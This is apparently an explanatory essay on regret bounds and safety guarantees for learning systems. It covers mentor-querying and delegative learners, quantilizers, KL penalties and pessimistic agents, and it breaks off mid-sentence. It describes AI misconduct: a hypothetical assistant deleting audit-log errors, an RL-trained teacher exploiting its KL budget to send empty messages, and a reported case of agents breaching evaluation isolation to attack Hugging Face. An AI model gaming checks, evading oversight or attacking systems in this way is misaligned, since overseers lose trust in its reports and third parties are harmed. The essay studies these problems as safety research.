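External regret is adequate when the AI has no noticeable effect on what it will face, as in weather forecasting. Arora's examples of systems that do have such an effect are self-driving cars among human drivers, trading programs and defences against hackers, where other people adapt to what the system does. Policy regret is the right comparison for these systems, because an AI can have low external regret even if it has made everything worse. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an algorithm that finds an action after which every option has a loss of 1, and then keeps taking that action. It loses at every step, but the external regret calculation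 assigns the same loss to every reference policy, so its regret stops growing.

An AI can do something similar without anyone designing it to. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) study predictive models that influence the data they later learn from. They prove that any algorithm with sublinear external regret produces a sequence of models that, taken together, look close to optimal in hindsight on the data they helped create. This holds however people respond to the predictions.

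Suppose a video service recommends angry videos, and its viewers gradually come to prefer them. Recommending angry videos then beats every alternative when judged by the resulting clicks, even if viewers would have been happier had the service never started recommending them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare such outcomes to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts the model. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) notes that such a model can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

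A competitor can also exploit the weaker test. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed that regulators audit pricing algorithms using data that sellers collect. A follow-up, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), showed that a rival can manipulate an algorithm into charging more than the competitive price if the algorithm only has to have low regret to the best fixed price in hindsight. The follow-up therefore defended a stricter measure, but found that a seller can still pass the audit by acting as though its costs were higher than they are.

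Policy regret also has a weakness, because it credits the AI for any influence that lowers its measured loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is predicting well under current conditions, from steering, which is changing the conditions to make prediction easier. Suppose the assistant delays complicated orders so often that doctors stop prescribing certain useful drug combinations. If its errors then fall from 14 to 8, its policy regret falls by 6, even though some patients are getting worse treatment. Policy regret would reflect this harm only if the loss included those patients' outcomes.

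Policy regret is also harder to measure in practice, because it depends on events that never happened. The hospital can calculate external regret from its audit, but the audit cannot show how careful the doctors would have been without the assistant. To estimate that, the hospital could leave the pharmacist in sole charge of a few randomly chosen wards. Comparing these with the other wards over the same months is more reliable than comparing the whole hospital with the previous year, because new drugs or a flu outbreak would affect both groups of wards. The trial would have to last long enough for the doctors' habits to change, and doctors who worked on both kinds of ward could carry habits between them.

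## What if a single mistake cannot be undone?

An AI can have very low average regret and still be almost certain to kill a patient. Suppose it adjusts a ventilator 10,000 times during one patient's stay, and a bad enough adjustment is fatal. The table compares the AI with a specialist who would otherwise do the job.

| | Specialist | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding a fatal error at each adjustment | 0.99999 | 0.999 |
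| Chance that the patient survives all 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.00005 |

The AI falls short of the specialist by less than 0.001 per adjustment. The additive regret is the sum of these shortfalls, 9.9, which is below Hedge's bound of 83 for four reference policies over 10,000 steps. The multiplicative regret is the specialist's overall chance of survival minus the AI's, or 0.90 out of a worst possible 1.

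The two measures are closely related because, for numbers between 0 and 1, the gap between two products is never larger than the sum of the step-by-step shortfalls. A small total shortfall is therefore enough to keep the patient nearly as safe as the specialist would, but a small average shortfall is not. To keep the patient's chance of survival within one percentage point of what the specialist would achieve, the AI could add a risk of only about one in a million per adjustment, or 0.011 over the whole stay. Sublinear regret is too weak for this because it lets the total keep growing. The patient needs subconstant regret, where the total goes to zero as the planned number of steps grows.

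### Could unused regret pay for one disaster?

Christiano and his readers argued about this in the comments under Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide to Christiano's plan for training safe AI assistants. The FAQ lists worst-case guarantees among the plan's main open problems. One commenter suggested that developers could use up the permitted regret during training, leaving little for the system to incur after deployment. Christiano called this "extremely infeasible". Developers would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

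The commenter then asked what use the proved bound was. If total regret is 1,000 below the bound, the model could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating it. Christiano agreed but said he needed only a lower limit on average performance. A developer who wanted a guaranteed good answer could run the task 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny part of training.

His reply makes sense for the task he had in mind, checking whether another model is safe. A failed check harms nobody, and if a tenth of the checks fail, the developer can repeat them and rely on the rest. The same reasoning does not apply to a ventilator patient, who cannot have 1,001 attempts. Christiano accepted that a deployed system might perform arbitrarily badly until it learned from new data, and that after a catastrophe it generally could not be corrected this way. He thought the hardest case was a model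 that failed by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it.

He hoped that training could produce models that stay well away from anything irreversible. Another commenter doubted that avoiding catastrophe could be separated from the rest of a large task. Splitting the task into many small decisions protects against independent errors, but a flaw in the model would probably make many decisions go wrong together.

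### Heaven or Hell

A learner that starts with no knowledge has the more basic problem of not knowing which actions are irreversible mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0. Imagine a second world, identical except that the two actions' effects are swapped. Whatever probabilities the learner uses for its first choice, it goes to Hell with probability at least one half in one of these worlds. Over 10,000 steps, its expected regret there is at least about 5,000. Refusing to try unknown actions does not help, because one of them may be the only way to Heaven.

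Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair of worlds to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when there may be traps. Most regret bounds avoid the difficulty by assuming that the learner can always recover, or that it is returned to the start after each episode. Others compare the learner with a better policy only from its current situation onwards. Like external regret, they ignore the harm of having entered Hell. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such measures explore at random, and so eventually enter every trap they encounter.

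The learner therefore needs outside information. It might start with a complete list of forbidden actions, or be able to ask somebody who already knows how to avoid the trap.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to an attack on critical infrastructure. At each step the learner sees a situation x and either acts on its own or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does the same.

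The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run, so regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{learner's action})$$

The learner never sees the payoffs. A doctor can see whether the patient died, but not whether the risk was 1% or 0.01%. The goal is that, as T grows, R_T and the share of steps on which the learner asks both approach zero.

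Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, if the share of steps on which a learner asks its mentor for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never causes one.

The proof represents each situation as a random number between 0 and 1 and allows two possible actions. It divides the range into equal sections. In each section, one action is always safe, and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing which action is always safe in one section gives no information about the next.

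Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, so the learner can only guess there, and it guesses wrong about half the time. If the peak risk is 1 in 20,000, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the learner has roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

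The number of sections matters because narrower sections also mean smaller risks. With a million sections, the peak risk would be 1 in 2 million, and even a learner that was wrong at every step would survive with probability at least 0.61. The proof needs many more sections than questions but many fewer than steps. Such a number always exists when the share of questions goes to zero.

### What makes the problem solvable

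The counterexample works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. This assumption has two versions.

In the first, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. The opponent may choose any sequence of situations.

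Some very simple classes fail this test. Suppose the pharmacist holds every order above a certain dose, and the learner has to discover the cutoff. An opponent who can specify doses with unlimited precision can force mistakes forever by always choosing a dose between the highest known to be acceptable and the lowest known to be too high. The second version covers this case because it requires only that the class have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of cutoffs is 1. However, the second version also requires the opponent to choose situations at random from a distribution that is not too concentrated on any small set of them.

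The learner also has to be able to apply one answer to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. If π^m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, they assume that for some constant L

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Using the mentor's answer for a similar situation x′ adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between x′ and the current situation. For example, an answer about a patient who weighs 70 kg should be nearly as safe for one who weighs 71 kg.

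This depends on how one measures distance. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would have to count as very different. The learner does not need the value of L or a way to describe situations as points in space, but it needs an accurate measure of how far a new case is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues concede that such a measure is like a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

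Without an assumption like this, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal. The learner would then have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues show is impossible even for simple policy classes and randomly chosen situations.

### The algorithm

Their algorithm combines a version of Hedge with a rule for unfamiliar cases:

1. The Hedge part proposes an action, based on how well each policy in the class has predicted the mentor's earlier answers.
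2. The learner finds the most similar case in which it asked about an unfamiliar situation and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that case is too different, the learner asks the mentor and follows the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. At randomly chosen steps it also asks about familiar cases, which keeps the Hedge part up to date.

The second step uses only cases with the same action because other cases provide little evidence about whether that action is safe. For example, if the mentor held a similar order, that is no evidence that approving this one is safe.

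Hedge limits how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the familiarity rule limits how dangerous each disagreement can be. Total added risk is at most the product of the two. The 2025 paper gives the simplest formulas for the trade-off. When situations vary along a single dimension, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they give:

| Planned steps | Questions | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk |
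|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The run of 100 million steps has more mistakes than the run of 10,000, but less total risk. The total can be lower, even though risk only accumulates during a run, because the learner chooses its settings for the planned length. In the longer run, it treats cases as familiar only if they are 100 times closer together than the shorter run would require, so each mistake matters much less.

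Plaut and colleagues also proved that additive regret goes to zero at the same rate. The important change from ordinary online learning is therefore the requirement that total regret go to zero. Once that requirement is met, it makes little difference whether the objective multiplies or adds the payoffs.

### From avoiding disaster to doing the job well

A ventilator that never harms the patient but never helps them breathe is useless. The 2025 paper extends the result to Markov decision processes, the standard model of tasks in which each action affects the next situation and earns a reward. The learner cannot reset, and it may be unable to leave some situations. The paper measures the learner's policy regret in reward, with the mentor as the reference policy, so a learner that enters Hell when the mentor would have entered Heaven has regret at every later step.

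The proof has three parts, each of which turns one kind of learner into another:

- **From constant feedback to occasional questions.** Take any learner that normally sees the right answer at every step, and let it learn only from k questions at random times. Its regret over T steps is at most T/k times what it would have been over k steps with constant feedback. Because the mentor's own policy is in the class, some policy predicts every answer perfectly. The original regret is then at most a constant or of order log k, instead of the usual √k, which would be too large for the later parts of the proof.
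- **From few mistakes to little added risk.** Add the rule about asking in unfamiliar cases.
- **From little added risk to high reward.** This part leaves the algorithm unchanged. The learner never sees payoffs, so the bound on added risk holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof chooses payoffs that track whether the learner is drifting into worse situations than the mentor would have reached. Reward regret is then at most T + 1 times the total added risk.

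In the second row of the table, a total added risk of 0.01 over 100 million steps therefore limits reward regret to about 1 million, or 1% of the maximum. Plaut and colleagues say their result is the first proof of sublinear regret for such problems with infinitely many possible situations.

The practical difficulty is the exponent. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

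$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Dividing by T gives an average of T^(−1/(2n+2)), which falls very slowly when n is large:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Average regret and share of questions after 1 million steps | Steps needed to bring both down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

Describing a patient's age, weight, kidney function, dose and current drugs could easily take ten numbers. At a billion decisions per second, 10²² decisions would take about 300,000 years. The bound on the total added risk falls at the same slow rate, so for ten numbers and a million steps it is about one half, which is too high to be reassuring.

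The rate is so slow because the learner must ask many questions to cover the space of possible situations. Halving the distance at which a case counts as familiar doubles the number of questions when n is 1, but multiplies it by 1,024 when n is 10. Irreversible mistakes do not seem to cause the slow rate, because Ortner and Ryabko had earlier obtained the same exponent for a related problem in which the learner can always recover. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the learner with a set of existing records, so that the mentor need not cover everything. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

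### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's method avoids the dependence on n by assuming finitely many situations, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The learner can delegate a step to the advisor, and it then observes what the advisor does.

At the start of each interval, the learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it has not yet discarded, and it delegates to the advisor if at least one of them implies that the advisor would never take that action. The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe.

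In Heaven or Hell, the learner then needs to delegate to the advisor only once. Suppose drug A is safe and drug B causes permanent damage, but the learner considers the reverse equally likely. Whichever drug the learner prefers, the advisor would never give it under one of the two hypotheses, so the learner delegates. The advisor gives drug A, which rules out the hypothesis that A is dangerous, and from then on the learner can give A by itself.

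The advisor must be what Kosoy calls "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has a probability greater than ε of taking one that is optimal in the long run. An advisor who chose at random among nine safe drugs would qualify with an ε of 0.1, even if only one of the drugs was best. The learner sees the rewards, so it can work out which drug is best and do better than the advisor. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner gets no feedback except the mentor's answers and is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor.

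Kosoy's bounds give later rewards less weight. If roughly H steps matter, regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). Ignoring constant factors, an H of 100 million gives a regret of 1% of H and only 100 delegations.

However, the constants are large. With N hypotheses, the worst-case bounds on both quantities include a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Regret of 10% then requires an H of about 10¹⁶. A hundred hypotheses is also very few, since the possible combinations of answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions about a hospital give 1,024. The true hypothesis must be on the list, and the learner has to keep updating the probability of every hypothesis on it.

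The learner also takes a risk when it discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η. If it discards the true one, it may treat a trap as safe. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is of order ηN, where N is the number of hypotheses, so having more hypotheses requires a lower threshold, which means more delegation.

### Objections to delegation

Kosoy first proposed delegation in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where only the advisor knows the reward. The advisor is a "soft maximiser", which usually prefers better actions but has some chance of taking any action. A commenter named Tom asked whether such an advisor would sometimes fall into the trap.

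Kosoy answered that the probability goes to zero as the planning horizon t grows, because the theorem requires the advisor to be more careful when more is at stake. In Kosoy's example, one action is a trap, a second earns nothing and a third earns 1 per step. The advisor may choose the second almost as often as the third, but the chance of choosing the trap must shrink faster than exp(−t^(2/3)). At a horizon of 1,000 steps, that expression is below 10⁻⁴³, far lower than any human's error rate.

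Tom also asked why the learner would not delegate every time. In the example, the advisor alone is guaranteed only slightly more than half the possible reward, because it wastes so many steps on the second action. The learner delegates for about t^(2/3) steps, sees which action the advisor chooses most often, and takes that one from then on. Tom suggested that delegating would still be better if a trap were infinitely bad. Kosoy replied that total utility in this framework always lies between 0 and 1, so the learner can accept a small enough risk.

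The last objection was that any fixed chance p of entering a trap causes regret of about pT, which is linear in T. This is correct for a single policy that runs forever. Kosoy's guarantee, however, covers a series of policies, one for each horizon, whose chance of entering a trap falls as the horizon grows. If that chance is 10% for 10,000 steps and 1% for 100 million, regret rises from 1,000 to 1 million, but regret per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Plaut and colleagues rely on the same idea when they adjust their settings to the planned length of the run. An operator who keeps a system running long past its planned horizon therefore loses the guarantee.

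*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) introduced the weaker conditions on the advisor that the 2019 paper uses. Kosoy acknowledged that these conditions were still unrealistic for humans and made the method unsuitable for preventing catastrophes with AI, since the advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe.

Michael Cohen commented that the result seemed to cover only ergodic environments, in which the learner can get from any situation to any other. That would exclude traps and defeat the purpose. But the step Cohen quoted assumes only that the learner can reach every situation from its starting point, not that it can get back, so the objection appears to be mistaken.

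### What the mentor must supply

Both models assume that the mentor always answers before the learner has to act. A hospital can usually hold a medication order until the pharmacist is free, but decisions about a ventilator cannot wait for somebody to return a call. Even in the easiest case, with one number per situation, Plaut and colleagues' formula gives about 32,000 questions over a million orders. These questions are unlikely to arrive evenly. When the hospital starts using a new drug, most orders for it will be unfamiliar at first, so the pharmacist will get many questions at once.

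The mentor must also be extremely safe, because the guarantee only limits the risk the AI adds to the mentor's own. The specialist with a 0.99999 chance of avoiding disaster per step has a 90% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 steps, but only a 0.005% chance of avoiding it for a million. An AI that matched this specialist over a million steps would satisfy the bound and almost certainly cause a catastrophe. For a 99% chance of avoiding disaster over a million steps, the mentor's risk per step would have to be about 1 in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that a mentor is that safe would take about 300 million decisions without a disaster, so no individual's record could establish it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

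The third requirement is consistency. Plaut and colleagues' mentor follows a fixed policy, so it gives the same answer whenever a situation recurs. Kosoy's advisor may choose at random, but the probabilities in each situation must stay the same. Real mentors often work in shifts. Suppose two pharmacists take turns at random and disagree on 1% of orders. Any fixed policy will mispredict the answer to about 5,000 orders in a million, whereas the formula behind the table of mistakes allows about 32.

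Disagreement does no harm if both answers are safe, but sometimes a patient is safe only if the same person's plan continues, as with the antibiotics that strengthen warfarin's effect. The hospital could make the answers predictable again by telling the learner who is on duty. That adds a number to the description of each situation, and going from one number to two raises the share of orders the learner asks about from 3% to 10% over a million orders.

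## Can an AI match its reference policies without doing what none of them would do?

Suppose the hospital's new assistant edits the audit log to delete all but 5 of its errors. The pharmacist made 12, so the assistant's measured regret is −7 and it passes easily. Nobody on the panel would have edited the log, but the regret bound limits only how much worse than the panel the assistant may score, not how it gets that score.

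In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them apart, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. A regret bound on the evaluation's scores would not have ruled out the attack.

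The hospital could add a heavy loss for editing the log, but it would have to anticipate every such trick. The alternative is to limit the assistant's behaviour directly, so that it stays close to what a trusted policy would do.

### Sampling from a reference's best actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method of this kind called a quantilizer, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It requires a reference policy that gives every possible action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the reference's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference. If q is 1, it imitates the reference, and as q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser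 limited to actions the reference might take.

If D(a) is the reference's probability of taking action a, and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[\text{harm}]$$

Suppose the pharmacist edits the audit log in one of every million actions, perhaps by accident, and that editing it gives the highest score. A maximiser would edit the log every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000 actions. The inequality covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, because it limits the probability of each action separately.

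Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on harm gets a better expected score. A method that takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the reference does must spread its choices over actions that make up at least a fraction q of the reference's probability. The quantilizer chooses from the best-scoring fraction q.

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. At the hospital, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per order gives a 63% chance of at least one edit to the log over 10,000 orders, compared with 1% for the pharmacist. The problem is worse if a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it takes three, and the pharmacist would take each of them 1% of the time, independently, and so cause the disaster once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that makes a fresh selection at each step could take all three with certainty if they scored best. Selecting among complete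 plans restores the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the hospital would then need to know how likely the pharmacist is to follow each plan.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when quantilization has an advantage by splitting true performance into the score and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive, and averages at least −k when the AI follows the human demonstrations, then the quantilizer's true performance is at least its score minus k/q. If k is 0.1 and q is 0.01, the deduction is 10, which could easily exceed the improvement in score.

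The guarantee fails if the hidden part has no upper limit. The demonstrations might then be good on average only because of a rare but very valuable action, such as a phone call that saves a patient's life. If the score ranks that action low, the quantilizer never takes it, and the actions it does take may be harmful on average. Pure imitation is the only safe choice in that case.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In pinball, a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored highly on all three tasks but did badly by the true measure, on which the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation on only one task, a hopping robot, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including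 pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes exact knowledge of the reference's probabilities, but these quantilizers had to learn them from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations.

### Penalties for straying from a reference

A more common method is to subtract a penalty from the AI's reward when its behaviour differs from the reference's. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If π is the AI's policy and π₀ the reference, then for a single decision

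$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The KL divergence of the AI's policy from a reference policy is the average evidence, measured in nats, that an observer who sees the AI's action would have that the AI chose it rather than the reference. If the reference takes an action 1% of the time and the AI always takes it, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the AI might take an action that the reference never takes, the divergence is infinite.

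A limit on KL divergence can still let an AI often do something its reference policy almost never does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats from its reference, and if the reference takes an action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 times. But another AI held only to the same 4.6-nat limit could take that action about 38% of the time. KL divergence is an average over all the AI's actions, so the AI can use its whole allowance to make one rare action common.

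Developers also need the reference's probabilities. They can't measure a pharmacist's probabilities directly, so they train a model to imitate people and use that model as the reference. Language models such as ChatGPT are the best-known example. Developers first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further for reward, with a KL penalty for departing from the base model.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue that this substitution can defeat the purpose of the penalty. Suppose the pharmacist would never edit the audit log, but the imitator has seen too few orders to be sure of that and gives it a probability of 0.5%. An AI that always edits the log then diverges from the imitator by only 5.3 nats, although its divergence from the pharmacist is infinite. An imitator trained to be accurate is unlikely to underestimate the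 probability of things the pharmacist does, but it may still give some probability to things the pharmacist would never do.

### Why an ideal imitator may be a poor reference

To see whether a better imitator would solve this, Cohen and colleagues considered an ideal one. It starts with every model of the demonstrator that a computer could run, and weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actions so far. Each extra bit in a model's program halves its starting weight, so simpler models start with more.

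Suppose an event has never happened, such as the first order for a newly approved drug. For every model of the pharmacist on the imitator's list, the list also contains a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on predicts whatever would maximise the AI's score. Both models fit the records equally well, because the records don't include the event. The twin's program needs extra bits to describe the event, the score and a way of searching for high-scoring policies. If it needs Δ extra bits, the twin has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

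The AI can therefore wait for the new drug and then start to maximise its score. This adds about Δ bits to its divergence from the imitator, or 14 nats if Δ is 20. The increase happens only once, however long the AI goes on maximising, because each further action raises the probability that the imitator assigns to the twins.

More training data helps little. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as the data grows, but Cohen and colleagues proved that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

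They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained one copy further to play a teacher, while a copy without this extra training played a student. The teacher's reward depended on how positive another model judged the student's replies to be. The teacher had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word).

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were also empty, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward every time. The first few empty messages used up much of the teacher's budget. After those, the base model gave further empty messages a high probability, so they used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less consistently. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the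 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and above the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations Mixtral was trained on had a teacher who kept silent while a student made polite remarks. If they are right, the AI teacher was further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. Lengthening the conversation with the same total budget lowered the divergence per token but did not make silence rarer, and with 20 nats it made silence more common. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could miss this.

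The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that an AI can push an imitator into simple, inhuman behaviour while incurring only a small penalty. The theorem guarantees a small penalty only if the best way to maximise a score is simple, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show this is usually the case.

A learned reference policy can also fail because its predictions are overconfident. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the range of actions the networks predicted shrank almost to a point when it should have been wide. The KL penalty grows as that range narrows, so it became enormous and pulled the robot towards predicted actions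 that were often poor. Training became slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a different kind of model, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations. But Cohen and colleagues' argument implies that this uncertainty is a safety problem, because an AI could exploit it.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference. This imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), acts on its own when it is confident and otherwise asks the demonstrator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the models' probabilities differ, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks for help.

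Suppose there are two plausible models of the pharmacist, and they are equally likely:

| | Approve | Hold | Edit the log | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | – |
| Ordinary imitator (the average) | 0.75 | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator (the minimum) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

The ordinary imitator assigns a 0.5% probability to editing the log, which a score-maximising AI can exploit. The pessimistic imitator gives that edit zero probability because, under one plausible model, the pharmacist would never make it.

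As long as the true model of the pharmacist is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the pharmacist does. An AI's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the pharmacist, so limiting the first also limits the second. The designers keep a model in the set if its weight is more than α times the total weight of the models at least as likely as it. To keep the true model in the set forever with probability 1 − δ, they must set α below δ times that model's starting weight. If the starting weight is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100 million.

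The imitator asks less often as it learns. The proof shows that the cubes of its probability of asking at each step add up to a finite total over all time. This limit is fairly weak. For instance, a probability of t^(−0.34) at step t satisfies it but still means about 14,000 questions in the first million steps.

The imitator can do much better on a simple problem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. On average, it asked the agent 487 times over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

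Nobody knows how to build a good pessimistic imitator for language models. Training several imitators and taking the minimum of their probabilities might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the imitators might miss the same possibility. An AI tied closely to human behaviour may also never get far beyond human ability.

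### Treating the unprecedented as dangerous

An AI could be free to pursue its score as long as it does nothing that is both new and potentially disastrous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, get this result by making the agent pessimistic about how the world works. Their agent collects the most likely models of the world until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. Because such an agent would rarely try anything new, it sometimes hands control to a mentor, and does so more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than it would.

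The safety proof uses twins again. For an event E that has never happened, the agent considers a world that matches everything it has seen but in which E would reduce all later rewards to zero. Past experience can't refute this possibility. If the agent takes the twin world seriously, its worst-case value for causing E is zero, so it does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E before it has a precedent is at least

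$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where β is the share of belief that the agent covers, w(μ) is the weight it initially gives the true world, and c_E is the twin's weight relative to that. If w(μ) and c_E are both 1 in 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to cover all but one part in 100 million of its belief.

The mentor only has to avoid the catastrophe; nobody has to define it or be able to recognise it. A pharmacist who sticks to familiar treatments may avoid a dangerous sequence of drugs without knowing it is dangerous, and might not object if an AI proposed it.

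The agent may nevertheless behave quite differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to prefer heads, so an observer can eventually tell the two apart, however pessimistic the agent is. This preference is harmless, but an agent could also learn to prefer a dangerous action that the mentor takes once in 10,000 orders. The rule about precedent no longer helps once the mentor has taken that action, but a quantilizer would limit how much more often the AI takes it than the mentor does.

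### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplified this design, allowed several mentors and proved how quickly the agent's performance catches up with theirs. The name refers to pay so good that an employee is afraid to leave. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats rewards as low as −L as possible, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose.

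The agent has an optimiser, which works out the policy with the highest expected value according to its beliefs. Value here is a weighted average of future rewards in which later rewards count for less. At each step, unless a mentor is already in the middle of a turn:

1. If the highest value the optimiser expects is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action for that step.
2. Whatever that value is, there is also a probability of t^(−1/3) at step t that a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer turn, or rollout.
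3. If neither of these happens, the optimiser acts.

With L = 999, the agent needs only a slight suspicion of disaster to give up control. If it believes with probability p that every future reward will be −999, its expected value is at most

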